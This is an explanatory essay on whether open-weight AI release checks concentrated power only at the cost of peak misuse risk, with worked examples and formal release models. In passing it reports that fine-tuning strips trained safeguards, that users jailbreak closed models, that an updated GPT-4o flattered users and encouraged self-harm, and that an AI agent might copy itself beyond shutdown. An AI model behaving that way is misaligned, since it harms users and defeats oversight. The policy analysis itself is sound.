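# Open-weight AI, concentrated power and misuse: do the benefit and the danger peak together?

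## Open weights and the two dangers they are said to affect

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Companies, universities and hobbyists use such models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Many people also defend them on political grounds, arguing that if advanced AI brings great power, publishing it should keep that power from concentrating in a few companies or states. Critics answer that publication gives criminals and terrorists the same abilities and cannot be reversed. Another objection is that published models restrain the powerful only when the models are nearly as good as the best in existence, which is also when they are most dangerous.

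### What a downloader gets

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of calculations. The weights are the fixed numbers in those calculations. During training, a computer rather than a programmer sets the weights, adjusting billions of them little by little as the model processes text and other data. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that grew out of a government summit in 2023. The result is a set of files, and anyone who has those files and computers powerful enough to run them has the model.

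The developer of a *closed model*, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights, and customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, instead let anyone download the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. OpenAI's best-known models are closed, but in August 2025 it published the weights of two others, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

People often call such releases "open source", which overstates what is released. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary*, open source traditionally means that the code, data and methods are public too, and AI developers often withhold these. Without them, a downloader cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for questions of power and misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify the model.

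The most common change is *fine-tuning*, a short further round of training on new examples, such as text in a minority language or a firm's legal documents. A downloader can also compress the model to run on cheaper machines, merge it with another, connect it to software tools so that it acts as an agent, and pass the altered version on, all without the developer's permission. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, observes that such changes take far less skill, money and computing power than training a new model. Because users can run the model on their own hardware, a hospital or a bank can use it to process confidential records without sending them to anyone else.

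*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risk of misuse from the largest open-weight models lies mainly with well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a great deal of computing power and expertise. The safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes open-weight models.

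### What the developer gives up

A company that hosts its own model can monitor how customers use it, limit the number of requests, investigate suspicious activity and cut off the people responsible. It can also improve the safeguards quickly and, as a last resort, switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to match public access to a model's capability, lists these controls. The company has none of them over a copy that someone has downloaded.

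*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. If the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded more than three million times a month, the company could have published a corrected model and asked everyone to switch, but it could not have forced them to.

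A developer can therefore release a closed model's weights at any later date but cannot take them back once they are released. Websites that host models can delete the files, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, though a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. Some developers don't rely on a host. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point from which anyone could withdraw a file. Licence terms also give developers little control over how a model is used. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese users put Meta's open-weight models to military purposes that Meta's licence explicitly forbids.

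Releasing a model's weights weakens its safeguards in much the same way. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and a downloader can leave them off. Others are refusals that the developer has trained into the weights, and further training can undo them. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They judge that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make the work tedious and expensive. Users also find wordings that get around the refusals of closed models (*jailbreaking*), but there the developer can see what they did and block it.

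Defenders of open weights accept most of this. In July 2026 a large part of the technology industry signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. The signatories acknowledge that developers lose control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose restrictions, partly because they are also concerned about concentrated power.

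### Two catastrophes

Critics of open release usually fear mass harm through misuse or uncontrolled deployment. *Misuse* here means deliberately using a model to attack others, above all by cyber or biological means. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner sets out the reasoning, which she describes as common in some AI safety circles. AI is getting better at programming and scientific research, and at some point those skills could make it much easier to disable critical infrastructure or create a new biological weapon. The world also contains enough people who would like to try. *Misuse risk* is the expected harm from all such attempts, so it depends on both how likely an attack is and how bad it would be.

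*Uncontrolled deployment* means running a model where nobody can monitor it, correct it or shut it down. It can happen without malice. If an AI agent working on rented computers copies itself elsewhere, the developer of a closed model can stop answering the agent's requests, but if the agent runs on downloaded weights, there may be nobody who can cut it off. The evidence that openness adds to this danger is weaker than the evidence on misuse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their catalogue of open-weight risks because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Z.AI has an interest in that finding, but Tse and colleagues report only an absence of evidence and say they will add the risk if evidence appears.

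The other catastrophe is lasting control by a small group. *Extreme power concentration*, a study by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which a handful of people make all of humanity's important decisions. Rulers and companies have always needed many other people to carry out very large projects, and any of those people might refuse. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 people at its peak. A sufficiently capable AI workforce could replace them and would not need persuading. A small group might use such a workforce to seize a government, to grow so rich that governments cease to matter, or to distort what everyone else reads and hears so badly that they don't notice the group taking control until it is too late.

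The group could be a company, a government, or a faction within either, such as a few executives or an official who commands military AI systems. People who worry about concentration often have different groups in mind. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to a handful of private companies deciding who may work on the most advanced systems, while granting that misuse is a real danger. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of those companies, wrote in July 2026 that he most feared authoritarian governments gaining permanent military superiority or repressing their own people with AI.

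The word "lasting" matters in this definition. Past dictatorships fell because workers went on strike, soldiers changed sides, neighbours intervened or the dictator died. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could make each of these less likely to end a dictatorship. Strikes lose their force when machines do the work, and an AI-run state could keep pursuing its founder's aims after the founder dies.

Releasing a model's weights can reduce the danger under one definition and increase it under the other. Suppose a company trains a model that finds unknown flaws in military software faster than any human team can. While the company keeps the model to itself, it has *exclusive access*, meaning that only one small group can use a decisive capability. Its leaders could break into a country's automated weapons and turn them on the government, which is one of the routes to a coup that 80,000 Hours describes.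 If the company publishes the weights, the armed forces can run the model on their own software and repair the flaws it finds, which makes the coup much harder. But an extortion gang can also download the model and use it to attack hospitals, which have nobody to do the repairs. The release has then made the world safer by the second definition, but it is a disaster by the first.

Both verdicts can be correct. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared the priorities that people bring to open models, including safety and a balanced distribution of power. It found that where the effects are uncertain, people tend to emphasise whichever benefit or risk belongs to the issue they already care about. Even 80,000 Hours, which ranks concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, concedes that catastrophic misuse would be much less likely if only one actor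 had dangerous capabilities.

### The claim

Stating the objection exactly requires a few more terms. The *frontier* is the set of the most capable models that exist on a given date. The *public frontier* leaves out models that companies hold back, so it may be lower. The *lag* is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between the best closed and the best open-weight model on a given date.

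Lag and gap can change independently. If closed models gain 12 points a year on some scale, a four-month lag means a gap of 4 points; if they gain 24, the same lag means a gap of 8. The research group Epoch AI reports both measures on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months and the average gap at 8 points. For cyber skills alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months in October. A *near-frontier release* is an open-weight release with a small capability gap, and a *trailing release* is one that is clearly behind on the day it appears.

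*Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow. If a search engine turns up the same instructions for an attack, a model that recites them adds little. NTIA adopted this measure so that regulators would not treat open models more harshly than equally dangerous technologies. But Bengio and colleagues point out that each release may add only a little to the risk from the one before, and so look acceptable, while the total risk rises substantially. The benefit to weigh against this risk is *anti-concentration value*, which is how much a release reduces the chance that a small group gains power others cannot resist.

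With these terms, the claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Openness checks power only if the released models are near the frontier.
2. Misuse risk is greatest for near-frontier releases.
3. Anti-concentration value and misuse risk therefore rise and fall with the same variable, the capability gap.

Conclusion: the check on power is available only at the highest price in misuse risk.

The first premise is based on the idea that power is relative. A group with exclusive access to a much better model can defend against whatever its opponents do with a worse one, and can attack where they have no defence. The industry letter relies on a similar idea when it argues that defenders need models comparable to their attackers'.

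Two considerations support the second premise. A more capable model can help with more serious attacks, and a release close to the frontier leaves defenders less time to prepare. Toner calls this time the *adaptation buffer*, the interval between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Software makers can use it to fix flaws a new model can find, if they get access to such a model before attackers do.

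Something close to the third premise already guides practice. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open-weight models whose risky capabilities approach or match the frontier, to focus governance on the releases with the most consequential risks and benefits.

Under this claim, trailing releases do not restrain anyone powerful, but they can still be useful for research, privacy and lowering prices. The claim is also not a case against near-frontier releases, because someone could accept all three premises and still publish if they thought lasting tyranny was both likely and worse than any attack.

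## The argument step by step, with a worked example

How well an open-weight model checks concentrated power depends on its *relative capability*, meaning how it compares with the closed models it is supposed to restrain. Misuse depends on *absolute capability*, set against the state of the defences. Someone who wants to make a virus or break into a hospital's computers only needs a model good enough for the task, even if much better models exist. The claim that the benefit and the danger peak together treats these two measures as the same, but they agree only under certain conditions.

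### Why a check needs a small gap

The case for the first premise begins with how AI abilities spread. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) expresses a new model's performance as p = f(i), where i is its developer's spending on computing power for training. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, f rises, so a given level of performance costs less and more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But a given budget also buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead while smaller developers are still reaching the old frontier.

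A small lead can be decisive when one side's gain is the other's loss. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a trader whose program is only slightly faster than anyone else's and who uses it to exploit tiny errors in market prices. A group trying to seize power and the people trying to stop it are in the same kind of contest. The lead matters most just after a new ability appears, when the biggest spenders may be the only ones who have it.

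Publishing the weights ends that monopoly, because people who download a model do not have to pay for its training. Some advocates therefore oppose any rule that would hold open models back. The August 2025 AI Frontiers commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* criticises researchers who want an enforced gap between closed and open releases.

The main difficulty with the first premise is that two groups with the same weights can have very different amounts of power. Running a model takes chips, and whoever has more chips can run more copies. Pilz and colleagues point out that the biggest spenders could keep a substantial advantage this way even after everyone's models were about equally good. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites figures according to which the United States has roughly three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing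 clusters and China has about 15%. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei as saying in August 2026 that open models only partly address the concentration of power, because people still need computing power to train and run them. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from the same month, observes that people who have a frontier model's weights can use the model but cannot improve on it.

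So a small gap does not guarantee a check, but a trailing model may sometimes provide one even when the gap is large. On some tasks, extra ability stops helping beyond a certain point. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a better program would add almost nothing. A trailing model can match the best one at a task like that. Some limits on power, such as not depending on a rival's servers, may not require equal ability at all.

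### Influence over AI and the ability to resist its owners

Advocates of open release often talk about distributing influence, or "democratising" AI, rather than about preventing a coup. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) sets out this argument before answering it. The economic argument is that if independent developers can build on published models, a handful of technology giants will not collect all the value that AI produces. Microsoft's industry letter made the same economic case three years later. The political argument is that the leading developers should not control a technology that could transform public life, because they are unelected and mainly serve themselves and their shareholders.

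Seger and colleagues answer by separating four things that "democratising" can mean:

- **Development.** Open release helps most here, because outsiders can examine and modify the model.
- **Use.** Outsiders can adapt a model to needs that its developer ignored. But people can also benefit from a system they never touch. A program that discovers drugs might also be able to design poisons, and a few trusted users could run it while everyone gets the medicines.
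- **Profits.** Users pay the developer no fee, and competitors can build rival products.
- **Governance.** Open release does least here, because it gives the general public almost no say in how companies develop and use AI. The decision to publish is itself one that a company usually makes alone.

Even in development, Seger and colleagues expect the effect to be limited, because few organisations have the computing power, data and staff to work at the frontier. In 2023 they put the computing cost of training a new model at $10 million to $100 million, and cited a projection of $1 billion to $10 billion in the coming years. Publishing a model can also strengthen the company that releases it. Outsiders improve the model for free, the company builds their improvements into its own products, and it can hire people who already know its tools. In the January 2025 edition of their safety report,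 Bengio and colleagues similarly judged that open weights were likely to increase competition among firms that build applications, but they were unsure whether open weights would increase or reduce competition among model developers.

Seger and colleagues prefer to distribute power by other means, such as regulation, citizens' assemblies, or a "golden share", held by a trust for the public, that can outvote all of a company's other shares. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has also pointed to the courts as a way to decentralise power. These remedies work as long as powerful people obey the law, but they offer less protection against a group that can use AI to overthrow the government that enforces the law.

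Seger and colleagues' answer weakens the general case for openness more than it weakens the first premise. Armed forces that use a published model to repair their software before a coup don't need to influence how the company trains its next model. If money and talent keep frontier development inside a few companies, as Seger and colleagues expect, most other people will get a near-frontier model of their own only if somebody publishes one.

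### Openness, close races and monopoly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined how openness affects monopoly in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), when the leading developers still published much of their research. He used "openness" mainly to mean the prompt release of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. If every developer has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them can then build systems close to the best, which makes the race to build superintelligent AI closer.

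In a close race, a single developer is less likely to become powerful enough to monopolise the benefits. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, who argued in 2015 that if everyone has AI powers, no small group can have an "AI superpower".

A close race also makes it harder for the leader to be careful. Bostrom imagines an AI system that needs six more months of work on control after everything else is finished. A developer with a two-year lead can do that work and stay ahead, but if its lead were only two months, a less careful rival would overtake it. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one. With enough competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

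This danger, unlike misuse, depends on relative capability. Whatever shrinks the leader's advantage makes monopoly less likely and caution harder to sustain, so Bostrom's argument links benefit and danger more tightly than the argument about misuse does. But it applies less strongly to published weights than to the openness he had in mind. Astral Codex Ten recalls that critics of OpenAI's original plan to be open assumed that advanced AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could become a frontier developer. But someone who has only the weights of a finished model lacks the means to train a better one.

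Bostrom also describes a situation in which openness makes monopoly *more* likely. Suppose that building an advanced AI takes k key ideas and that a group working in secret must find all of them itself. If a lone researcher finds any given idea in time with probability p, the chance of finding them all is p^k. A larger team has a higher probability q for each idea, so it is (q/p)^k times as likely to find them all, and this ratio grows quickly with k. As an invented example, let p be 1%. A team of ten such researchers then has a q of about 9.6%. If the AI takes three ideas, the team is about 870 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If everyone shares their discoveries and only one idea is missing, the team is less than ten times as likely. Openness therefore gives a small group a better chance of controlling the future when computing power is plentiful and one last insight is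 enough.

Bostrom tentatively concludes that openness probably makes the political side of the problem worse for anyone whose main aim is to prevent existential catastrophe. He gives weight to the fact that openness lowers the chance of monopoly, but it also makes it less likely that the world will have a single decision-making authority able to solve global problems, and he thinks the lack of one could be catastrophic. He imagines a future in which anyone can cheaply engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, while protection remains prohibitively expensive. The chance that someone releases the organism rises with the number of independent groups that have the technology. He adds that people who give priority to those alive today have more reason to welcome a close race, because it increases the chance that many people will share in the benefits.

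### Why misuse need not follow the gap

There is also a good case for the second premise, that misuse risk is greatest for near-frontier releases. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to appear first in models from the developers that spend the most. If they are right, a near-frontier release is the first to make such an ability available to everyone.

Developers also can't easily make a model useful without making it dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make frontier models valuable seem to be the same ones that make them dangerous. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, it tested the model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting for biological work. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the best models on the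 test came within five points of human experts' estimated score.

Publication also helps defenders, and with ordinary software it usually helps them more. Attackers could have found many of the flaws in the software anyway, while programmers can fix them quickly and send the repair to users automatically. Seger and colleagues draw on Shevlane and Dafoe, who tentatively expect publication to favour attackers as AI models become more capable. Solutions to AI misuse take longer to find and are rarely complete, and some require changes to society rather than to software.

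But the danger comes from what a model can do, not from its gap to the frontier. Pilz and colleagues use "Capability X" to mean an ability that a model gains when its performance passes a fixed level. If Capability X is the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon and even the best model lacks it, publishing that model does not create this danger, although its gap to the frontier is zero. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in Anthropic's July 2026 statement. A published model that does have Capability X keeps it even after ten models have overtaken it.

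An old model can even become more dangerous as newer models surpass it, because it becomes cheaper to run. Gomes cites a Stanford report's finding that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A small group may later be able to afford an attack that once required an expensive computing cluster.

Better defences reduce the danger, so it matters a lot how quickly people can build them. Seger and colleagues say that some models will be too risky to publish "at least initially", but may become safe to publish as society grows more resilient. But Amodei expects defence against an engineered pandemic to take years of practical work even in the best case, while attackers with a capable model might be able to turn a virus into a weapon quickly.

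A wide gap between the leading developer's model and weaker ones can help defenders. If the leading model finds software flaws that weaker models cannot, its developer can help others repair them before attackers catch up. But this protection depends on the developer using its advantage for everyone's benefit, and the same advantage would let it overpower everyone else. The protection may also fail in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find cures for poisons designed with a somewhat weaker one.

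Gomes calls the equalising potential and the security risks of open weights "inseparable", by which he means that the same published weights that give a country independence also let someone remove the safeguards. That is true of any release, including the small models for ordinary servers that he recommends to countries without advanced chips. His claim resembles the third premise, but it doesn't imply that the benefit and the risk are greatest at the same time.

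### A worked example

A simple calculation shows when they move together. All the numbers are invented:

- The frontier gains 20 points a year on some scale of ability.
- Serious misuse becomes possible at 100 points.
- Defenders need 9 months to prepare, starting when the frontier first reaches 100.
- Open-weight models check the power of frontier developers only if the gap is under 10 points.

The gap is the frontier's speed multiplied by the lag. The *exposed period* is the time when attackers have an open-weight model at 100 points but defenders are not yet ready. It equals the defenders' preparation time minus the lag, or zero if the lag is longer.

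Suppose open-weight models are 4 months behind. The gap is 20 × 4/12, or 6.7 points, so the check works. Attackers can download a dangerous model in month 4, and defenders are ready in month 9, which leaves 5 exposed months. With no lag, the gap is zero and the exposed period lasts 9 months. With a 12-month lag, defenders are ready 3 months before attackers can download the dangerous model, but the gap is 20 points and the check fails. The check and the danger are either both present or both absent at each of these three lags, so the original claim is correct for them.

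The table adds two variations, one with a faster frontier and one with slower defences.

| Lag | Gap at 20 points a year | Gap at 40 points a year | Exposed period if defences take 9 months | Exposed period if defences take 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0 points | 0 points | 9 months | 36 months |
| 4 months | 6.7 points | 13.3 points | 5 months | 32 months |
| 12 months | 20 points | 40 points | 0 months | 24 months |

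If the frontier gains 40 points a year, the 4-month lag means a gap of 13.3 points, and the check fails. There are still 5 exposed months, because neither the lag nor the defenders' preparation time has changed. But attackers gain more during those months, because open-weight models reach about 117 points by the end, compared with 108 at the slower speed. The models may also have gained another dangerous ability by then, which defenders would have to start preparing for separately.

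If the frontier again advances 20 points a year but defences take 36 months, as they might against a biological weapon, a 12-month lag leaves a 20-point gap, which is too wide for a check. The lag does shorten the exposed period, but only from 36 months to 24.

In every column the benefit and the danger are both greatest at a lag of zero, but they disappear at different lags. The check ends when the lag reaches the largest tolerable gap divided by the frontier's speed, which in the original example is 10/20 of a year, or 6 months. The exposed period disappears when the lag reaches the defenders' preparation time of 9 months. A release 8 months behind therefore has a gap of 13.3 points, too large to provide a check, and still leaves one exposed month. If defenders needed only 3 months, a release 4 months behind would provide a check without exposing anyone.

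The original claim therefore requires that the frontier has passed the level at which serious misuse becomes possible and that defenders are not ready yet. For the check and the danger to end at the same lag, the time defenders need to prepare must also equal the largest tolerable gap divided by the frontier's speed. There is no obvious reason for these two quantities to stay equal. Faster progress shortens the lag at which the check fails, while the time defenders need may depend on factories, clinical trials or hospital budgets. But if AI speeds up defence just as much, both shrink in proportion.

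The example is heavily simplified. It assumes sharp thresholds, whereas Pilz and colleagues note that most thresholds in AI performance are gradual. It puts every ability on one scale, although a model may be close to the frontier in biology and far behind in hacking. It also treats the lag as given, while game-theoretic papers model when a developer would choose to release.

### Four cases

Depending on the numbers, an open-weight release can provide a check, create a danger, do both or do neither.

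*Check without danger* occurs when the gap is small and serious misuse is either not yet possible or no longer a threat. If the frontier is at 80 points and the best open-weight model is at 75, the check works and nobody can use either model for a serious attack. This case also occurs after defenders have finished preparing, as long as open-weight models are still close behind and have not gained a new dangerous ability.

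A developer might try to stay in this case by publishing its models while they are harmless and stopping when they become dangerous. Bostrom considers a similar plan and finds it attractive because openness has fewer drawbacks in the early stages. But he points out that a developer who can stop publishing at the critical moment has not credibly committed itself to sharing advanced AI. In the example, such a developer would stop at 100 points, and the gap would then grow by 20 points a year just as the frontier became powerful enough to matter.

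The original claim describes *both together*. In the example, this situation arises when the lag is 4 months, the frontier gains 20 points a year and defences take 9 months. Refusing to publish would avoid 5 months of exposure but give up the check for as long as the refusal lasted.

The *neither* case occurs when open-weight models trail so far that defenders are ready first, as with the 12-month lag in the original example. The release then adds little danger, but any restraint on the leading developer must come from competitors, laws or governments.

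The original claim overlooks the case of *danger without check*. Its conclusion addresses the opposite case, denying that a check can come without danger. But the third premise also implies that the danger fades along with the check, and two variations of the example contradict this, one with a faster frontier and one with slower defences. In both, open-weight models are too weak to restrain the leading developer but still strong enough for a serious attack.

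This matters for proposals to keep open models a fixed time behind the frontier. Under the original claim, such a delay trades a check on power for safety. But when defences take 36 months, a 12-month delay gives up the check and removes only a third of the exposed period. Faster defence shortens the exposed period without widening the gap. If defenders in the original example could prepare in 4 months instead of 9, a release with a 4-month lag would leave no exposed period and still provide the check.

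## Formal models of when to release and when to wait

The worked example took the lag between closed and open-weight models as given. But developers choose when to release model weights, and several researchers have modelled that choice, mostly by working out how a delay changes the contest between attackers and defenders.

### What each side gains from publication

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the weights of the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed an argument from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually publish it after warning the maker. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe examined whether this argument applies to AI.

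Shevlane and Dafoe start from what attackers and defenders would have had without the publication. Attackers gain little if they would have made the same discovery themselves or lack the skill to apply it. The biggest gains go to those in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the knowledge but could not have found it. For a scientific paper, these are mainly skilled groups that narrowly missed the idea. Releasing a model's weights mainly helps groups that could not afford to train it.

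Defenders benefit only if a remedy exists and they can spread it cheaply. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. AI misuse is often more like this case than like a software flaw. Criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone exploited the habit of recognising people by voice, which nobody can patch. Software might detect a fake voice, but somebody would have to monitor ordinary calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade the detector.

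Developers often defend a release by saying that a rival will soon publish something similar. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this defence and tell researchers to ask which policy they would want the whole field to follow. If every developer used this defence, nobody would wait. But a developer that cannot influence its rivals may gain very little time by holding back alone.

### The adaptation buffer

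In a related argument about time, Toner separates policies that target the frontier from policies that target a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice to engineer smallpox. Any fixed level keeps getting cheaper to reach, so she compares restricting access to it with controlling a nuclear bomb that needs less and less uranium. Eventually, inspectors would have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

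Because dangerous abilities will spread, Toner wants governments to use the adaptation buffer to prepare. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities. Her suggestions include helping power and water companies rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so societies should also reduce the harm that a given level of spread does.

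The main objection is that a buffer helps only if somebody uses it. Toner largely accepts this, and says that each threat will require several large and urgent projects. She adds that the buffer may still be too short, for example if a new technique suddenly makes models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Even a rich defender can waste the time: Transformer's *The Pentagon is already suffering the consequences of banning Anthropic* criticised the US defence department for cutting itself off from Anthropic's Mythos model while defenders still had an advantage.

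### Whom withholding delays

When a developer withholds a model, some people get an equally useful one elsewhere. They may steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries, train a copy on the closed model's answers or use a foreign release. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) builds a mathematical model of this with three groups who want the capability. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, have the means to look for substitutes. Opportunistic adversaries attack only if access is cheap and easy. Defenders are scattered organisations and software maintainers, many of them short of money.

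Commey assumes that a group's chance of finding a substitute stays constant over time. At a rate of λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). In the baseline, whose numbers are all illustrative, sophisticated adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and defenders a rate of 0.70, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

Releasing a model helps only people who would otherwise have no substitute. After one year of withholding, there is a 39% chance that sophisticated adversaries still lack one and a 50% chance that defenders do. If the model is equally useful to both, immediate release therefore helps defenders more. The result can reverse if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release benefits adversaries 3.7 times as much as defenders. Opportunistic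 adversaries have almost no other source, so they get nearly the full benefit of any release.

To judge whether withholding is worthwhile, Commey adds up the effects on society over time:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the flow of benefits such as privacy, competition and local control, and H is the flow of harm, which grows with adversaries' advantage over defenders and also includes opportunistic misuse. I is a one-off expected loss, for instance from being unable to recall published weights. The discount rate ρ, which is 0.35 in the baseline, makes later effects count less.

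The case for withholding weakens as sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster. In a simplified version of the model, release can become the better choice once they find substitutes faster than some threshold rate. But if there is enough opportunistic misuse, withholding is better no matter how fast they find them.

The condition is simplest when a hostile state already has an equivalent model. Withholding does nothing to stop that state, and release with safeguards is better if

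Δb + Δh − Δm > ρΔI

where Δh is the yearly harm that defenders prevent with the released model, Δm is the extra opportunistic misuse, and Δb and ΔI are the changes in other benefits and in one-off losses. In the baseline, Δb is 0.26 a year, Δm is 0.21 a year and ΔI is 0.38. Release then wins if defenders prevent harm worth more than about 0.08 a year.

Commey compares four policies, first with the baseline numbers and then with 2,048 other combinations.

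| Policy | Welfare in the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, public release later | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate open release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate open release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The shares depend on the ranges that Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges are narrow and in 32.3% when they are wide. Safeguards help even though sophisticated users can remove them, because they deter some casual misuse.

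In the baseline, the best plan gives selected defenders the model 1.72 years before everyone else. That is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so the length is not a recommendation. A head start also works only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do so at a rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the probability is

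μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. The baseline value of μ is 2.5, which gives a 72% chance of success. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ = 4), a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time, and even an unlimited one would succeed only one time in nine. This is the objection to Toner's buffer in mathematical form.

Concentrated power has only a small place in Commey's welfare function. Competition is one item in the flow of benefits, and "political capture" is one of several events that could cause a one-off loss under controlled access. The baseline sets that loss to zero. In other cases the analyst picks its size, so it does not grow as the developer's lead widens.

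Even a small loss of this kind could change the ranking. In Commey's formula, immediate safeguarded release becomes better than the 1.72-year head start once the loss under controlled access exceeds about 0.10, roughly a quarter of the baseline loss from the irreversibility of safeguarded release. A shorter head start might still be better than immediate release.

### Release to defenders first

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, study the head start in more detail, but only for software flaws. They use a Stackelberg game, in which the developer commits to a decision first and the defender and attacker respond. The developer can publish a new model at once, give it to the defender up to 48 weeks before the attacker, or keep it from both. The defender and attacker then compete week by week over the same flaws, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

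Patching takes more steps than attacking. The attacker has to find a flaw and write code that takes advantage of it (an exploit), and can then attack every week. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test that it doesn't break anything and ship it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it, Landolt and colleagues estimate from industry data. The patch can also help the attacker, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to locate the flaw.

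Each player's weekly chance of completing a step depends on which AI model it has. If the chance is κ, the step takes 1/κ weeks on average. The table applies this formula to the paper's estimates for a single flaw, ignoring the attacker's shortcut through the patch. The models are OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

| Who has which model | Attacker's exploit is ready after | Defender's patch ships after |
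|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39.3 weeks | 34.7 weeks |
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

The exploit is ready three weeks before the patch when both sides have Mythos Preview, but the patch comes first if the attacker has only Opus 4.6.

The full game gives a similar result. Landolt and colleagues measure the defender's welfare in units of the damage from one week's attack on a completely unpatched flaw. Moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 but improves welfare only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22. Keeping the attacker one generation behind raises welfare to −9.47 and lowers the frequency to 0.26. They conclude that the defender's welfare depends on its lead over the attacker,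 not on the level of ability they share. They call this lead a capability gap, meaning a gap between defender and attacker rather than between closed and open-weight models.

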